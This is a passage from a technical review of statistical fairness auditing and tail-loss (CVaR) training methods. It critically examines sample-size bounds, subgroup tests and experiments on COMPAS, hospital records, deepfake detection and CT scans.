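| CVaR of gaps, people drawn at random | $\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal G\rvert}/(\varepsilon^2(1-\beta))+1/(\varepsilon^4(1-\beta)^2)$ | 2 million | 34 million |
| CVaR of gaps, auditor chooses the groups | $1/(\varepsilon^4(1-\beta)^2)$ | 1 million | 1 million |

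Even with this saving, an audit for gaps of ten percentage points could still need millions of people. The last row also assumes that no group's weight exceeds a small fraction of ε⁴, which is 0.0001 here, so there must be well over 10,000 groups. The auditor must also be able to find two people from any group, which is impossible if some combinations of attributes have no members.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights, any test on randomly drawn people needs a sample that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|\mathcal G|}$. A better algorithm could improve the constants but not that growth rate.

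### What the simulations found

The main simulations used ten yes-or-no attributes, which make 1,024 groups. A random fifth of the groups had a favourable-outcome rate of 0.05 and the rest had 0.5. Each test's score is the area under the curve of its false negatives plotted against its false positives, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The test of the maximum gap always scored above 0.3, while the CVaR test scored below 0.2 with 300 people. When all groups had equal weight and the auditor could choose among them, the CVaR test was almost perfect with only 100 people, or two from each of about 50 groups, and no other method matched that even with 1,500 people. With very unequal weights and 512 people, sampling in proportion to $w_g^{2/3}$ kept false positives under 10% wherever false negatives were above 20%.

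The rival test was easy to beat because it uses the largest observed gap. If 300 people are spread over 1,024 equal groups, most occupied groups contain one person, and the observed rate in each of those groups must be 0 or 1. The largest observed gap is then at least 0.5 whether or not the classifier is fair. Even so, the paper describes the two tests as performing similarly with equal weights, 512 people and random sampling, which is hard to reconcile with the scores above.

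The simulated unfairness also suited the CVaR test because it affected a fifth of the groups. With equal weights, the average rate is 0.41, so the badly served groups have a gap of 0.36. These groups fill any tail of 20% or less, which makes the CVaR equal to the maximum gap. The two measures differ most when a single small group has a bad rate, and the simulations never included that case.

A further calculation gives an upper limit on the number of groups an auditor could test with 50,000 people and ε = 0.1. For the maximum gap, the limit is about 199,000 groups, so eighteen attributes are too many. For CVaR at a tail share of 10%, Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a limit of $2^{25.2}$, or 39 million groups, although their printed formula gives about $2^{29.9}$. Both limits come from proofs of impossibility. Above them, no test can have an error rate below 45%, which is barely better than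 tossing a coin. The calculation doesn't show that any test works below them, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that an auditor could reliably test a model with 25 attributes.

### What a pass or an alarm leaves open

Suppose a classifier's error rate is 50 percentage points higher in 1,000 of the 1,048,576 groups than in all the others. With equal weights and a tail share of 10%, the tail holds about 105,000 groups, so the CVaR of the gaps is about 0.005. It wouldn't reach 0.1 until nearly 20,000 groups had the higher rate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their test could overlook rare groups. They expect this to be uncommon in practice but leave checking this to later work.

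An alarm can also go off when every group's gap is well below ε. At ε = 0.1 (ten percentage points) and a tail share of 10%, the cutoff for $V$ is 0.0005. If half the groups are 2.3 points above the average and half are 2.3 points below, $V$ is 0.00053, so a large enough sample will set off the alarm. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover only classifiers whose groups are exactly equal and those whose CVaR is at least ε. Most real classifiers probably fall in between.

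The alarm doesn't show which groups caused it either. $V$ adds up evidence from many groups, each with perhaps two people in the sample, and it counts a rate far below the average the same way as one far above it, so the groups responsible may be the ones the classifier serves best. To identify them, the auditor needs a second, larger sample from the suspected groups.

The result depends heavily on the weights, which the auditor chooses. If the weights are population shares, the group with all twenty attributes in the earlier example has a weight of about one in a hundred trillion, so its gap has almost no effect on the result. Equal weights count that group as much as the largest one, but they also maximise the entropy and therefore the sample size the audit needs. An auditor who is worried about one small group can give it a weight as large as the whole tail, which makes the CVaR at least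 as large as that group's gap. But this protects only a group the auditor already had in mind, and a handful of such groups would be easier to audit directly.

The published guarantees apply only to outcomes of 0 or 1, so they don't cover the weighted Nursery loss. Extending them looks feasible, because multiplying the losses of two people from the same group would give an unbiased estimate of $m_g^2$ for any loss.

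### Discounting small groups

A different way to make the problem manageable is to consider every possible group but let small ones count for less. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, define

$$\max_G\; w(G)\,\big|\mathbb E[X\mid G]-\mathbb E[X]\big|,$$

where $X$ is a person's loss and $G$ can be any set of people, whether or not a recorded attribute picks them out. Here the weight multiplies the group's gap, and the weights don't have to add up to 1.

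If every group has a weight of 1, no method can estimate this quantity from a sample. Replacing a tiny fraction of any population with some people whose loss is 0 and others whose loss is 1 creates groups with those average losses, so the largest gap becomes at least 0.5. But a sample will probably contain none of these people.

Khani and colleagues therefore set the weight to $P(G)^k$, the group's population share raised to a power $k$ between 0 and 1. If the discrepancy at $k=\tfrac12$ is 0.1, a group with 25% of the population has a gap of at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The limit is 0.5 for a group with 4% of the population and 1, the largest gap possible, for a group with 1%.

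A smaller $k$ discounts small groups less but requires more data. The sample needed for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^{2+2/k}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 people for $k=1$, a million for $k=\tfrac12$ and ten billion for $k=\tfrac14$. The calculation is quick despite the number of possible groups, because the auditor can sort people by loss and check only the groups made up of those with the largest losses or those with the smallest. One of these groups always attains the maximum.

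CVaR is a special case of the same idea. If groups at least as large as the tail share have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0, the largest gap above the average is CVaR minus the average loss. CVaR gives a tighter limit for groups exactly as large as the tail share. Suppose 5% of a population have a loss of 0.925 and the rest have none. The discrepancy at $k=\tfrac12$ is 0.196, which limits the average loss of any quarter of the population to 0.44. CVaR at a tail share of 25% is 0.185, the highest average loss that any quarter can have. The discrepancy's limit is looser, but it covers groups of every size with a single number.

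It also helps to interpret the CVaR test. When the weights are population shares, $V$ is what Khani and colleagues call coarse loss variance. They show that, for groups defined by the recorded attributes, the discrepancy at $k=\tfrac12$ is at most $\sqrt{V}$. Any combination of groups with a total share $s$ therefore has a gap of at most $\sqrt{V/s}$. If $V$ is 0.0005, the limit is 0.07 for a tenth of the population, but it is too large to be useful for one person in a million.

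In experiments on four common fairness datasets, the discrepancy differed more between training and test data when $k$ was small, as the theory predicts. Khani and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty on coarse loss variance within each true class. On data from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, the penalty cut the difference in false positive rates between white and Black defendants from 0.18 to 0.02, while accuracy fell from 0.668 to 0.661.

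### Certifying or flagging named groups

An auditor with a short list of groups usually wants to know which ones have a problem. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives two procedures, one to certify that a model is fair and one to flag groups with large gaps.

Both procedures assume values for the gaps, such as zero, and find the smallest change to the weights of the sampled people that would make the assumption true in the sample. If a small change is enough, the data are compatible with the assumption. Both procedures measure the change by $-2\sum_i\ln(np_i)$, where $n$ is the number of people sampled and $p_i$ is the new weight of person $i$. If the assumed values are correct for all $m$ groups, the distribution of this measure approaches a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of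 the losses.

The auditor certifies the model if the data don't reject the hypothesis that the gaps are zero. This is a weak certificate, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. If 25 people in a group have an error rate of 30% and the target is 20%, the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the model would pass. A finite-sample upper bound, by contrast, is higher when the sample is small.

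To flag groups, the auditor tests each one against a tolerated gap and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ groups with the smallest p-values. Tang and colleagues prove that when the groups don't overlap and the target is known in advance, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly is at most $\alpha$ in large samples.

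In simulations with ten groups and 8,000 people, the paper's 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times. A simplified version contained them 94.9% of the time. With 4,000 people, it finished a set of runs in about two seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. Ten groups is far fewer than a million, however, and the theory assumes that no group's share is close to zero.

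Tang and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, comparing groups by positive predictive value, the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffended. (Their abstract uses the term "positive prediction rate", which would be the share rated high-risk.) The method flagged African American men under 25 because their positive predictive value was more than one percentage point higher than that of white defendants. A high-risk rating was therefore more often correct for these men, which is compatible with COMPAS's higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

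For African American defendants as a whole, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.018 to 0.058, which is too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if all 2,174 people in the analysis were African American and the value for white defendants were exact. The error in the estimated comparison value shrinks no faster than the error in the group's own average, so the auditor can't ignore it, although one of the theorems states that estimating this value from the data makes no difference in large samples. A correct interval would be wider and might include zero. Some of the flagged groups also combine age with sex and others combine age with race, so groups in the full list probably overlap, and the proof about false flags covers only groups that don't.

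### Asking the model to compare people

The other methods need a sample of the model's decisions. A company may not want to release these, because a rival could use them to copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) lets the auditor submit one person from each group and receive only the differences between the model's decisions. For two loan applicants, the difference is 0 if the model makes the same decision for both and 1 or −1 if it approves only one of them.

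A bias probe is a function that predicts these differences. The auditor starts with all the probes that a known class of models could produce. At each step, the auditor asks about a combination of people on which the remaining probes disagree, then discards the probes that predicted the answer wrongly. Any probe left at the end can be used to estimate the largest difference in approval rates between two groups and to find where it arises. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final probe is wrong on at most a fraction ε of combinations, so each estimated difference is within 2ε of the true value, apart from sampling error in the pool of people.

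The number of questions the auditor has to ask depends on the class of models. The hardest classes contain many probes that each differ from a reference probe on only one combination, because the auditor has to ask about each of those combinations to rule the probes out. Ajarra and Basu call the largest possible number of such combinations the multi-star number and use it to prove upper and lower limits on the number of questions. Estimating each group's rate directly takes about $k/\varepsilon^2$ decisions for $k$ groups, whatever the class.

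On COMPAS with two groups, the method's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier active audit. A version that repeats each question with similar people was only slightly less accurate when the model owner tried to hide unfairness. Its error rose from 0.019 with honest answers to 0.021 when the owner could falsify answers with a probability of 0.4.

The method's confidentiality is limited, because an answer of 1 can only mean that the model approved the first applicant and rejected the second. With more groups, the model is less likely to make the same decision for everyone in a question, and a single difference reveals all the decisions. The method also doesn't scale to a million groups, because each question would need a person from every group and the answer would contain about 550 billion comparisons. The real datasets in the experiments had only a few groups (German Credit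 had four), and the method could be useful for audits of that size.

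## Does training on tail loss help the groups with the highest error?

There is only weak evidence that retraining a classifier to lower its tail loss helps the groups with the highest error. In a comparison on the hospital records of more than 260,000 patients, training for the worst group rarely beat ordinary training for any group. Reported gains were larger in some later experiments, but they often came with more errors of another kind or depended on a single training run.

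### What changes in a training step

In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of cases and calculates the gradient of each case's loss, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise that loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way against the average gradient. Training on tail loss works the same way, except that it changes how much each case counts toward the average.

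To minimise CVaR over individual cases, Ju, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, first find the value of ρ that attains the minimum in Rockafellar and Uryasev's identity for the batch. Then they update the parameters θ using only the cases above it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{(1-\beta)m}\sum_{i:\,X_i>\rho}\nabla X_i.$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases in the batch, $X_i$ is the loss on case $i$, and η is the step size. With ten cases and a tail share of 20%, the two cases with the largest losses each get a weight of one half, and the other eight have no effect on the step.

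A developer who knows everyone's group can train for the worst named group instead. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, describe an algorithm called Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation). It keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group and updates the weights before the parameters:

$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\gamma L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{\gamma L_h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_g w_g\nabla L_g,$$

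where $L_g$ is the group's average loss in the batch and γ sets how fast the weights move. (The printed formula omits the old weights from the denominator, so its new weights wouldn't add up to 1.) Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3. With γ = 1, the worse group's weight rises to 0.55 after one step and to 0.60 after another if the losses stay the same. It approaches 1 if the gap never closes.

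Reweighting is a broader family. The simplest version draws equally many cases from every group. Intrinsic reweighting, which Li, Yao and colleagues proposed in *Alpha and Prejudice*, needs no group labels and asks how much each case would help the tail. If $T$ is the average loss of the batch's worst cases, Li, Yao and colleagues set

$$v_i=\frac{\max(0,\;\nabla T\cdot\nabla X_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\;\nabla T\cdot\nabla X_j)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i v_i\nabla X_i.$$

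A case gets a positive weight if a gradient step that lowers its loss would also lower the tail loss. If the gradient of the tail loss is (1, 0), a case with gradient (0.5, 2) gets a positive weight and a case with gradient (−1, 1) doesn't. This holds even if the first case has the smaller loss, so an easy case can receive more weight than a hard one.

### Models that fit every training case

A large neural network can learn to classify every training case correctly, including the mislabelled ones. Its zero-one loss is 0 for everyone in the training data, so the average loss, the CVaR and the loss of the worst group are all 0. Suppose this network is wrong about 5% of new people from the majority and 30% from a minority. The training losses don't show this difference, so no method that only reweights them can adjust for it. Zhai and colleagues credit this point to Shiori Sagawa and others,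 who also found that worst-group training overfits easily.

Developers usually train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which never reaches 0, so the weights still have some effect. *Robust Fair Disease Diagnosis in CT Images* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton showing that the effect is small once a model can separate the classes. One remedy is to stop training early. Another is to use losses on people outside the training set to decide when to stop or which model to keep.

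Tail training also concentrates on cases with wrong labels, which tend to have large losses. Zhai and colleagues suggest combining their algorithm with DORO, which ignores a fraction of the largest losses in each batch. This protects against wrong labels but could also remove the people the developer wanted to help.

A model can have a low loss on new cases and still fail on others. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, trained image models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Accuracy was 92.0% for waterbirds shown against water, 93.2% after Mansouri moved the same birds to other water backgrounds, and 40.6% after moving them to land. Tail training can correct this reliance on the background only if the training data include waterbirds on land.

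Mansouri also computes CVaR over groups, but of a quantity that is large when the data contain little information about the label after the background is discounted. The training experiments show that increasing this information doesn't always improve predictions. The audit of the real images can't show whether a tail average is better than a plain maximum, because with four equally weighted groups and β = 0.95, the tail contains only the worst group.

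### Boosting with randomised classifiers

Under zero-one loss, the deterministic classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, so Zhai and colleagues train many classifiers and pick one at random for each prediction. They use boosting, which trains each new classifier mainly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

Every training case starts with the same weight. After each model, the algorithm sets the weight of case $i$ in proportion to

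$$e^{\eta\,(\text{number of earlier models that misclassified case } i)}.$$

With their setting of η = 1, a case gets about 20 times the weight of one that three fewer models have misclassified. The next model must do well on the heavily weighted cases, and may therefore make new mistakes on cases that the earlier models got right.

The theory assumes a training procedure that always returns a model with a weighted error of at most $g$, whatever the weights. Then after $T$ models, with a suitable η, no training case has an expected loss above

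$$g+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases. A limit on every case is also a limit on CVaR at any tail share. The guarantee is loose in practice. For 50,000 cases, getting the second term down to 0.1 takes more than 500 models. Zhai and colleagues trained 100 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which leaves that term at about 0.23. It also applies only to the training data.

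Finally, the algorithm chooses how often to use each model by minimising CVaR on a validation set. This step is quick, so a developer can change the tail share without retraining the models.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, on celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour (CelebA), and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeating each experiment five times. In their charts, the randomised classifier had a much lower CVaR than an ordinarily trained model on all four datasets when the tail share was small. When the tail share was large, the two had about the same CVaR, because the algorithm gave nearly all the weight to the first model, which was trained in the ordinary way. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as training one.

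These results are less informative about groups because the experiments measured the tail of individual expected losses and did not report error rates for named groups. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group loss. They also write that the improvement came from "lowering the accuracy over samples in the majority group".

Part of the gain may come from randomness alone. Zhai and colleagues prove that, at the same average error, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one. They did not compare boosting with a random choice among several ordinarily trained models, which would be a stronger test. Randomness also means that people who reapply may get a different result. A credit card applicant with an 80% chance of refusal each time has a 67% chance of at least one approval in five independent applications.

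### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tested worst-group training on a larger scale. They used three American databases of hospital records, with 212,140, 30,680 and 21,139 patients. The models predicted death in hospital in all three databases, and also predicted long stays and readmission within 30 days in the largest. They defined groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, or by age.

The study compared ordinary training on all patients' data with separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, choosing the final model by its worst group's performance, and five versions of Group DRO. A quarter of the patients were held out for the final test. None of these alternatives consistently improved predictions over ordinary training, whether overall, for the worst group or for each group separately.

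The detailed results for deaths in the largest database include a few exceptions. Equal sampling lowered calibration error, the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies, by 0.0035 from 0.0065 for Black patients. Group DRO lowered it by 0.0037 from 0.0068 for patients aged 75 to 90. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Choosing models by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but not the worst group's. In the two intensive care databases, ordinary training did best for every group.

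One reason for the disappointing results may be that the group with the highest loss isn't necessarily the one with the worst predictions. In the largest database, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave everyone the death rate of their age group would have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.04 for the young patients and 0.17 for the old ones, so group DRO would give more weight to the old patients. But the actual model ranked patients equally badly in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73 in each. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tried correcting for death rates and using the AUC to set the group weights. Neither solved the problem, and the AUC version did the most harm to younger patients when the groups were defined by age.

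The study could have missed real improvements in small groups. The death rates and group sizes imply that the test data contained only about 40 deaths among patients under 30 and about 40 among Black patients. The confidence interval for the young patients' AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.80. The study also used large models with plenty of data and did not test CVaR over individual patients.

### Better decisions without retraining

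A small change in a risk score matters to a patient only if it changes the treatment. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures what patients would gain from decisions about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. American guidelines base these decisions on a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, with cutoffs of 7.5% and 20%.

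They assumed that a statin cuts anyone's risk by 27.5% and that its harm is the same for everyone. If treatment is just worthwhile at a risk of 7.5%, its harm must be equivalent to 0.275 × 7.5, or about 2.1 percentage points of risk. A patient whose risk is 20% gains 5.5 points from the drug and loses 2.1, for a net gain of 3.4. Their formula for a group's net benefit simplifies to

$$(\text{share treated})\times0.275\times(\text{risk among those treated}-\text{cutoff}).$$

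If a clinic treats 30% of a group and those patients have an average risk of 20%, the net benefit is 0.0103, equivalent to preventing about ten heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 people in the group.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, Group DRO, and penalties for differences between groups. They used insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. At the standard cutoffs, separate models and the AUC version of Group DRO gave slightly more net benefit to some groups. They then adjusted the cutoffs for each model's calibration errors. For instance, if people with a score of 10% actually have a risk of 7.5%, a clinic that intends to treat people at 7.5% risk or higher would use a score of 10% as its cutoff. After this adjustment, no method gave any group more net benefit than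 ordinary training.

The small gains therefore came from better calibration near the cutoff, and a developer can get the same gains by moving the cutoff. Another experiment penalised the models when true and false positive rates differed between groups. Strong penalties made the rates more equal but lowered the AUC in every group, a form of levelling down. Adjusting the cutoffs recovered most of the lost net benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

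These conclusions assume that doctors record heart attacks equally reliably in every group and that a clinic can treat everyone above the cutoff. If doctors are more likely to leave heart attacks unrecorded in one group, a model that matches the records will underestimate that group's risk.

Later work has changed the target to net benefit, but has not changed the result. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes raising net benefit in the group where it is lowest. If treatment is unlimited, a developer can use the most beneficial model for each group, which helps the worst-off group without making the others worse off. If treatment is limited, favouring an underserved group can lower the total benefit. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) introduce a smooth approximation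 of net benefit that a developer can train on directly. It is meant to improve decisions at a chosen threshold, not to protect the worst-off group.

### Deepfakes and false alarms

Some of the most favourable results for CVaR training come from Ju and colleagues' work on detecting deepfakes, realistic images or videos in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. Detectors sometimes label genuine images as fake, more often for some groups than for others. Ju and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates among eight groups defined by race and sex.

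They trained detectors on CVaR over individual cases and on a nested CVaR, which takes the CVaR of the losses within each group and then the CVaR of those group values. The inner CVaR is meant to offset the imbalance between real and fake images, because the rarer kind is assumed to have larger losses. But it selects images by loss alone, so it gives the rarer kind no extra weight if those images are easy to classify.

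The results for one detector, called Xception, on two datasets were as follows. The FaceForensics++ figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset and training | Gap in false positive rates (points) | Overall false positive rate | Fakes detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, ordinary | 24.0 | 19.3% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| FaceForensics++, CVaR over cases | 13.8 | 13.4% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
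| FaceForensics++, nested CVaR | 11.5 | 12.2% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Celeb-DF, ordinary | 11.8 | 13.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| Celeb-DF, CVaR over cases | 2.5 | 2.4% | 87.4% | 89.4% |
| Celeb-DF, nested CVaR | 3.8 | 2.1% | 84.5% | 87.2% |

On FaceForensics++, both methods narrowed the gap with almost no loss in overall performance. The gap varied a lot between runs, so the improvement is about 1.5 standard errors for CVaR over cases and 2.9 for the nested version. In a separate single-run comparison on this dataset, Group DRO widened the gap from 17.9 to 21.9 points, and discarding data until all eight groups were the same size widened it to 28.9.

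On Celeb-DF, the detectors raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more fakes. The share of fakes missed rose from about 4% to 15% with nested CVaR. Detection rates also became less equal by race. The gaps between each racial group's detection rate and the overall rate added up to 21 percentage points with ordinary training and 31 with nested CVaR.

Much of this looks like the effect of raising the cutoff. The AUC on Celeb-DF rose slightly, from 0.972 to 0.980, so the retrained detector was no worse at ranking fakes above genuine images. But Ju and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for every detector, and fewer fakes scored above it after retraining. They had also tuned the methods to minimise differences in false positive rates, while allowing the AUC to fall by up to 5%. A fairer test would choose a cutoff for each detector that gives the same overall false positive rate, then compare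 the groups. Without it, the experiments can't separate the benefit of CVaR training from that of flagging fewer images, which a developer can achieve by raising the original detector's cutoff.

### Five women with a rare cancer

Li, Ding and colleagues addressed groups and rare classes together. Their models classified chest scans as healthy, COVID-19 or one of two lung cancers. Of the 734 training scans, 84 showed squamous cell carcinoma, and only five of those were from women.

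The researchers combined CVaR over the two sexes with logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score during training, so the model has to learn to give rare classes higher scores from the scan itself. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, and averaged it over the four classes and then over the sexes. The best setting raised this average from 0.741 with ordinary training to 0.840 and cut the gap between the sexes from 0.109 to 0.024. The share of women with squamous cell carcinoma whom the model recognised rose from 0.08 to 0.46, which fits an increase from one to six out of 13 women.

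This is weak evidence for the method. Li, Ding and colleagues used one random seed and chose the best setting on the same 155 scans they report results for. When they repeated the best run with the same seed and code on a different graphics processor, the score fell from 0.840 to 0.754. CVaR alone scored 0.817, higher than seven of their nine combined runs, although they write that the combined method beat each of its components in every configuration.

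It's also doubtful whether the training minimised CVaR over the sexes. The scans are so large that each batch contained only two. About half the batches would include only one sex, and in the others, the "group loss" for each sex was the loss of a single patient. The method would then put more weight on whichever of the two patients had the higher loss, even if that patient's sex had the lower average loss.

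### How many cases are in the tail?

Small batches are also a problem for CVaR over individuals. Li, Yao and colleagues compared intrinsic reweighting with CVaR on four datasets, setting the tail share to the smallest group's share of the training set. In the Law School data, which concern success in the bar exam, that share was 2.7%. With a batch of 128 people, each CVaR step therefore uses only the three with the highest losses.

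The table gives the accuracy for the worst-off of four groups, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a method that was given everyone's group during training.

| Dataset | Tail share | CVaR | Intrinsic reweighting | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.8% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law School | 2.7% | 57.1% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 9.5% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| CelebA | 7.2% | 64.8% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

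On COMPAS, the classifier trained on CVaR had an accuracy below 50% on the worst-off group. On Adult, its overall accuracy was 75%, while predicting a low income for everyone would be about 80% accurate, given the class ratio that Li, Yao and colleagues report. Intrinsic reweighting did much better and nearly matched the method that used group labels. But the comparison did not include ordinary training, so the table doesn't show whether CVaR training or intrinsic reweighting improved on it.

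Larger batches make each step less erratic, but the total number of training cases still limits what a model can learn about its tail. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess over VaR is positive for at most a share 1 − β of people, so its variance is at most 1 − β. Dividing by the tail share, as in the formula for CVaR, gives a standard error of at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)\,n}}.$$

A developer needs 4,000 people at a tail share of 10%, and 20,000 at 2%, to guarantee a standard error of 0.05 for one fixed model. This is consistent with the growth rate in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Training requires more data because it searches among many models and tends to find one whose tail loss is lower on the training data than its true tail loss.

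Reweighting doesn't add information about people who are missing from the data. Li, Ding and colleagues' model had only five women with squamous cell carcinoma to learn from, however much weight they were given. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require collecting more data from that group, or recording features that better predict its outcomes.

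## When can a valid bound give the wrong verdict on fairness?

A shortage of data about one group can mislead an auditor as well as a developer. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on a sample of 500 people from one group and 100 from another. At δ = 0.05 and a tail share of 10%, the KS bound on CVaR is 0.55 for the larger sample and 1 for the smaller one. Both bounds are valid and differ only because of the sample sizes, but an auditor who compares them may conclude that the classifier fails the group with the smaller sample.

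With 100 people, the KS margin is 0.122, which is wider than the tail, so the bound is 1 whatever the losses are. A tighter method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When no one in the sample has a loss, the exact limit is 0.06 with 500 people and 0.30 with 100. If five of the 500 had a loss of 1 and the rest had none, the limit would be 0.21, still lower than the 0.30 for the 100 people with no losses.

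Snell and colleagues suggest making a risk measure equal across groups. A developer who equalized the bounds instead of the actual losses could cause harm. Giving eight of the 500 people in the larger group a loss of 1 would raise that group's bound from 0.06 to 0.29, almost closing the gap without benefiting anyone in the smaller group.

### What a claim about a gap requires

To compare two groups, an auditor needs a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on each group's CVaR. If all four hold, the gap is at most

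$$\max(U_1-L_2,\;U_2-L_1),$$

as Deng and colleagues show for any risk measure. If $L_1$ is above $U_2$, group 1 fares worse by at least $L_1-U_2$. For 95% confidence in the whole statement, the auditor can use δ = 0.0125 for each bound.

Suppose 30 of 500 people in one group and 5 of 500 in another have a loss of 1, and everyone else has a loss of 0. The sample CVaRs are 0.6 and 0.1. The KS bounds run from 0 to 1 for the first group and from 0 to 0.76 for the second, so they don't show a gap. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, they would put the gap between 0.08 and 0.81. Exact binomial limits, which work when every loss is 0 or 1, show a gap of more than 0.1 with the original samples.

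The burden of proof matters most for small groups. If an auditor passes a group only when its upper bound is below some limit, many small groups will fail however well the classifier serves them. If the auditor fails a group only when its lower bound is above the limit, small groups get almost no protection. For example, in a sample of 100, the KS lower bound would be 0 even if 12 people had a loss of 1, which would make the sample's CVaR 1. An auditor therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided", for groups that need more data.

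### Choosing the weights after seeing the losses

Snell and colleagues point out that a user can change the tail measure after seeing the data "within some range" and keep a valid bound. This works because the limits cover the whole distribution of one loss. Changing the class weights, however, changes the losses, so the old limits don't apply to the new distribution. For instance, a bottom-rank applicant whose set contains all five ranks has a loss of 0.5 when the class weight is 0.5 and 0.1 when it is 0.9.

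If an auditor tries ten weightings with δ = 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50%. The actual chance is probably much lower, because all ten use the same predictions. But an auditor who reports the lowest bound chooses the one most likely to be too low.

The remedy is the correction that Snell and colleagues use for a list of thresholds. The auditor writes down $M$ weightings in advance and uses δ/$M$ for each. For 500 people with no losses and a tail share of 10%, the cost is:

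| Weightings on the list | δ for each | KS bound | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

The list also covers every blend of its weightings without further adjustment. A person's loss is linear in the class weights, and CVaR is convex, so the CVaR under a blend is never more than the same weighted average of the separate CVaRs. If the bound is 0.5 under the school's weights and 0.7 under the parents', it is 0.6 for weights halfway between them, even if the two sides agree on that compromise after seeing the results.

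Suppose everyone can agree only that each class weight should be between 0.5 and 0.9. The auditor can avoid the correction by computing each applicant's loss at both ends of the range and keeping the higher one. No weight in between can give a higher loss, so a single bound on the CVaR of the losses kept covers every weighting in the range with the full δ of 0.05.

That bound is more conservative than a bound for one weighting. In the earlier example of a classifier that misses 20 applicants from each rank, the CVaR was 0.625 with equal weights and 0.865 with the weights from the Nursery experiment. Taking the higher loss for each person raises the CVaR to 0.925.

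### Wrong labels in the tail

Suppose a classifier gives every applicant the right rank, but the records wrongly put 2% of applicants in the top rank. Each of these applicants appears to have a loss of 0.925. They make up a fifth of the worst tenth, so the CVaR for that tenth is 0.185 instead of 0.

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, CVaR changes by at most $e/(1-\beta)$, because changing one person's loss changes that person's excess over ρ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's identity by at most 1. Wrong labels for 1% of people can move CVaR by up to 0.1 at a tail share of 10%, and by up to 0.5 at a tail share of 2%. At a tail share of 10%, an auditor who is confident that no more than 1% of a group's labels are wrong can allow for these errors by adding 0.1 to the upper bound and subtracting 0.1 from the lower one.

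Losses with no maximum are more sensitive to altered data. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) show that if an auditor knows only a limit on the average squared loss, the possible change in CVaR grows with the square root of the share of altered data. The square root of 1% is 10%, so a few bad records can change CVaR substantially. To reduce this effect, they divide the sample into blocks, cap the largest values in each block and take a median across the blocks, so that a few corrupted blocks have little influence.

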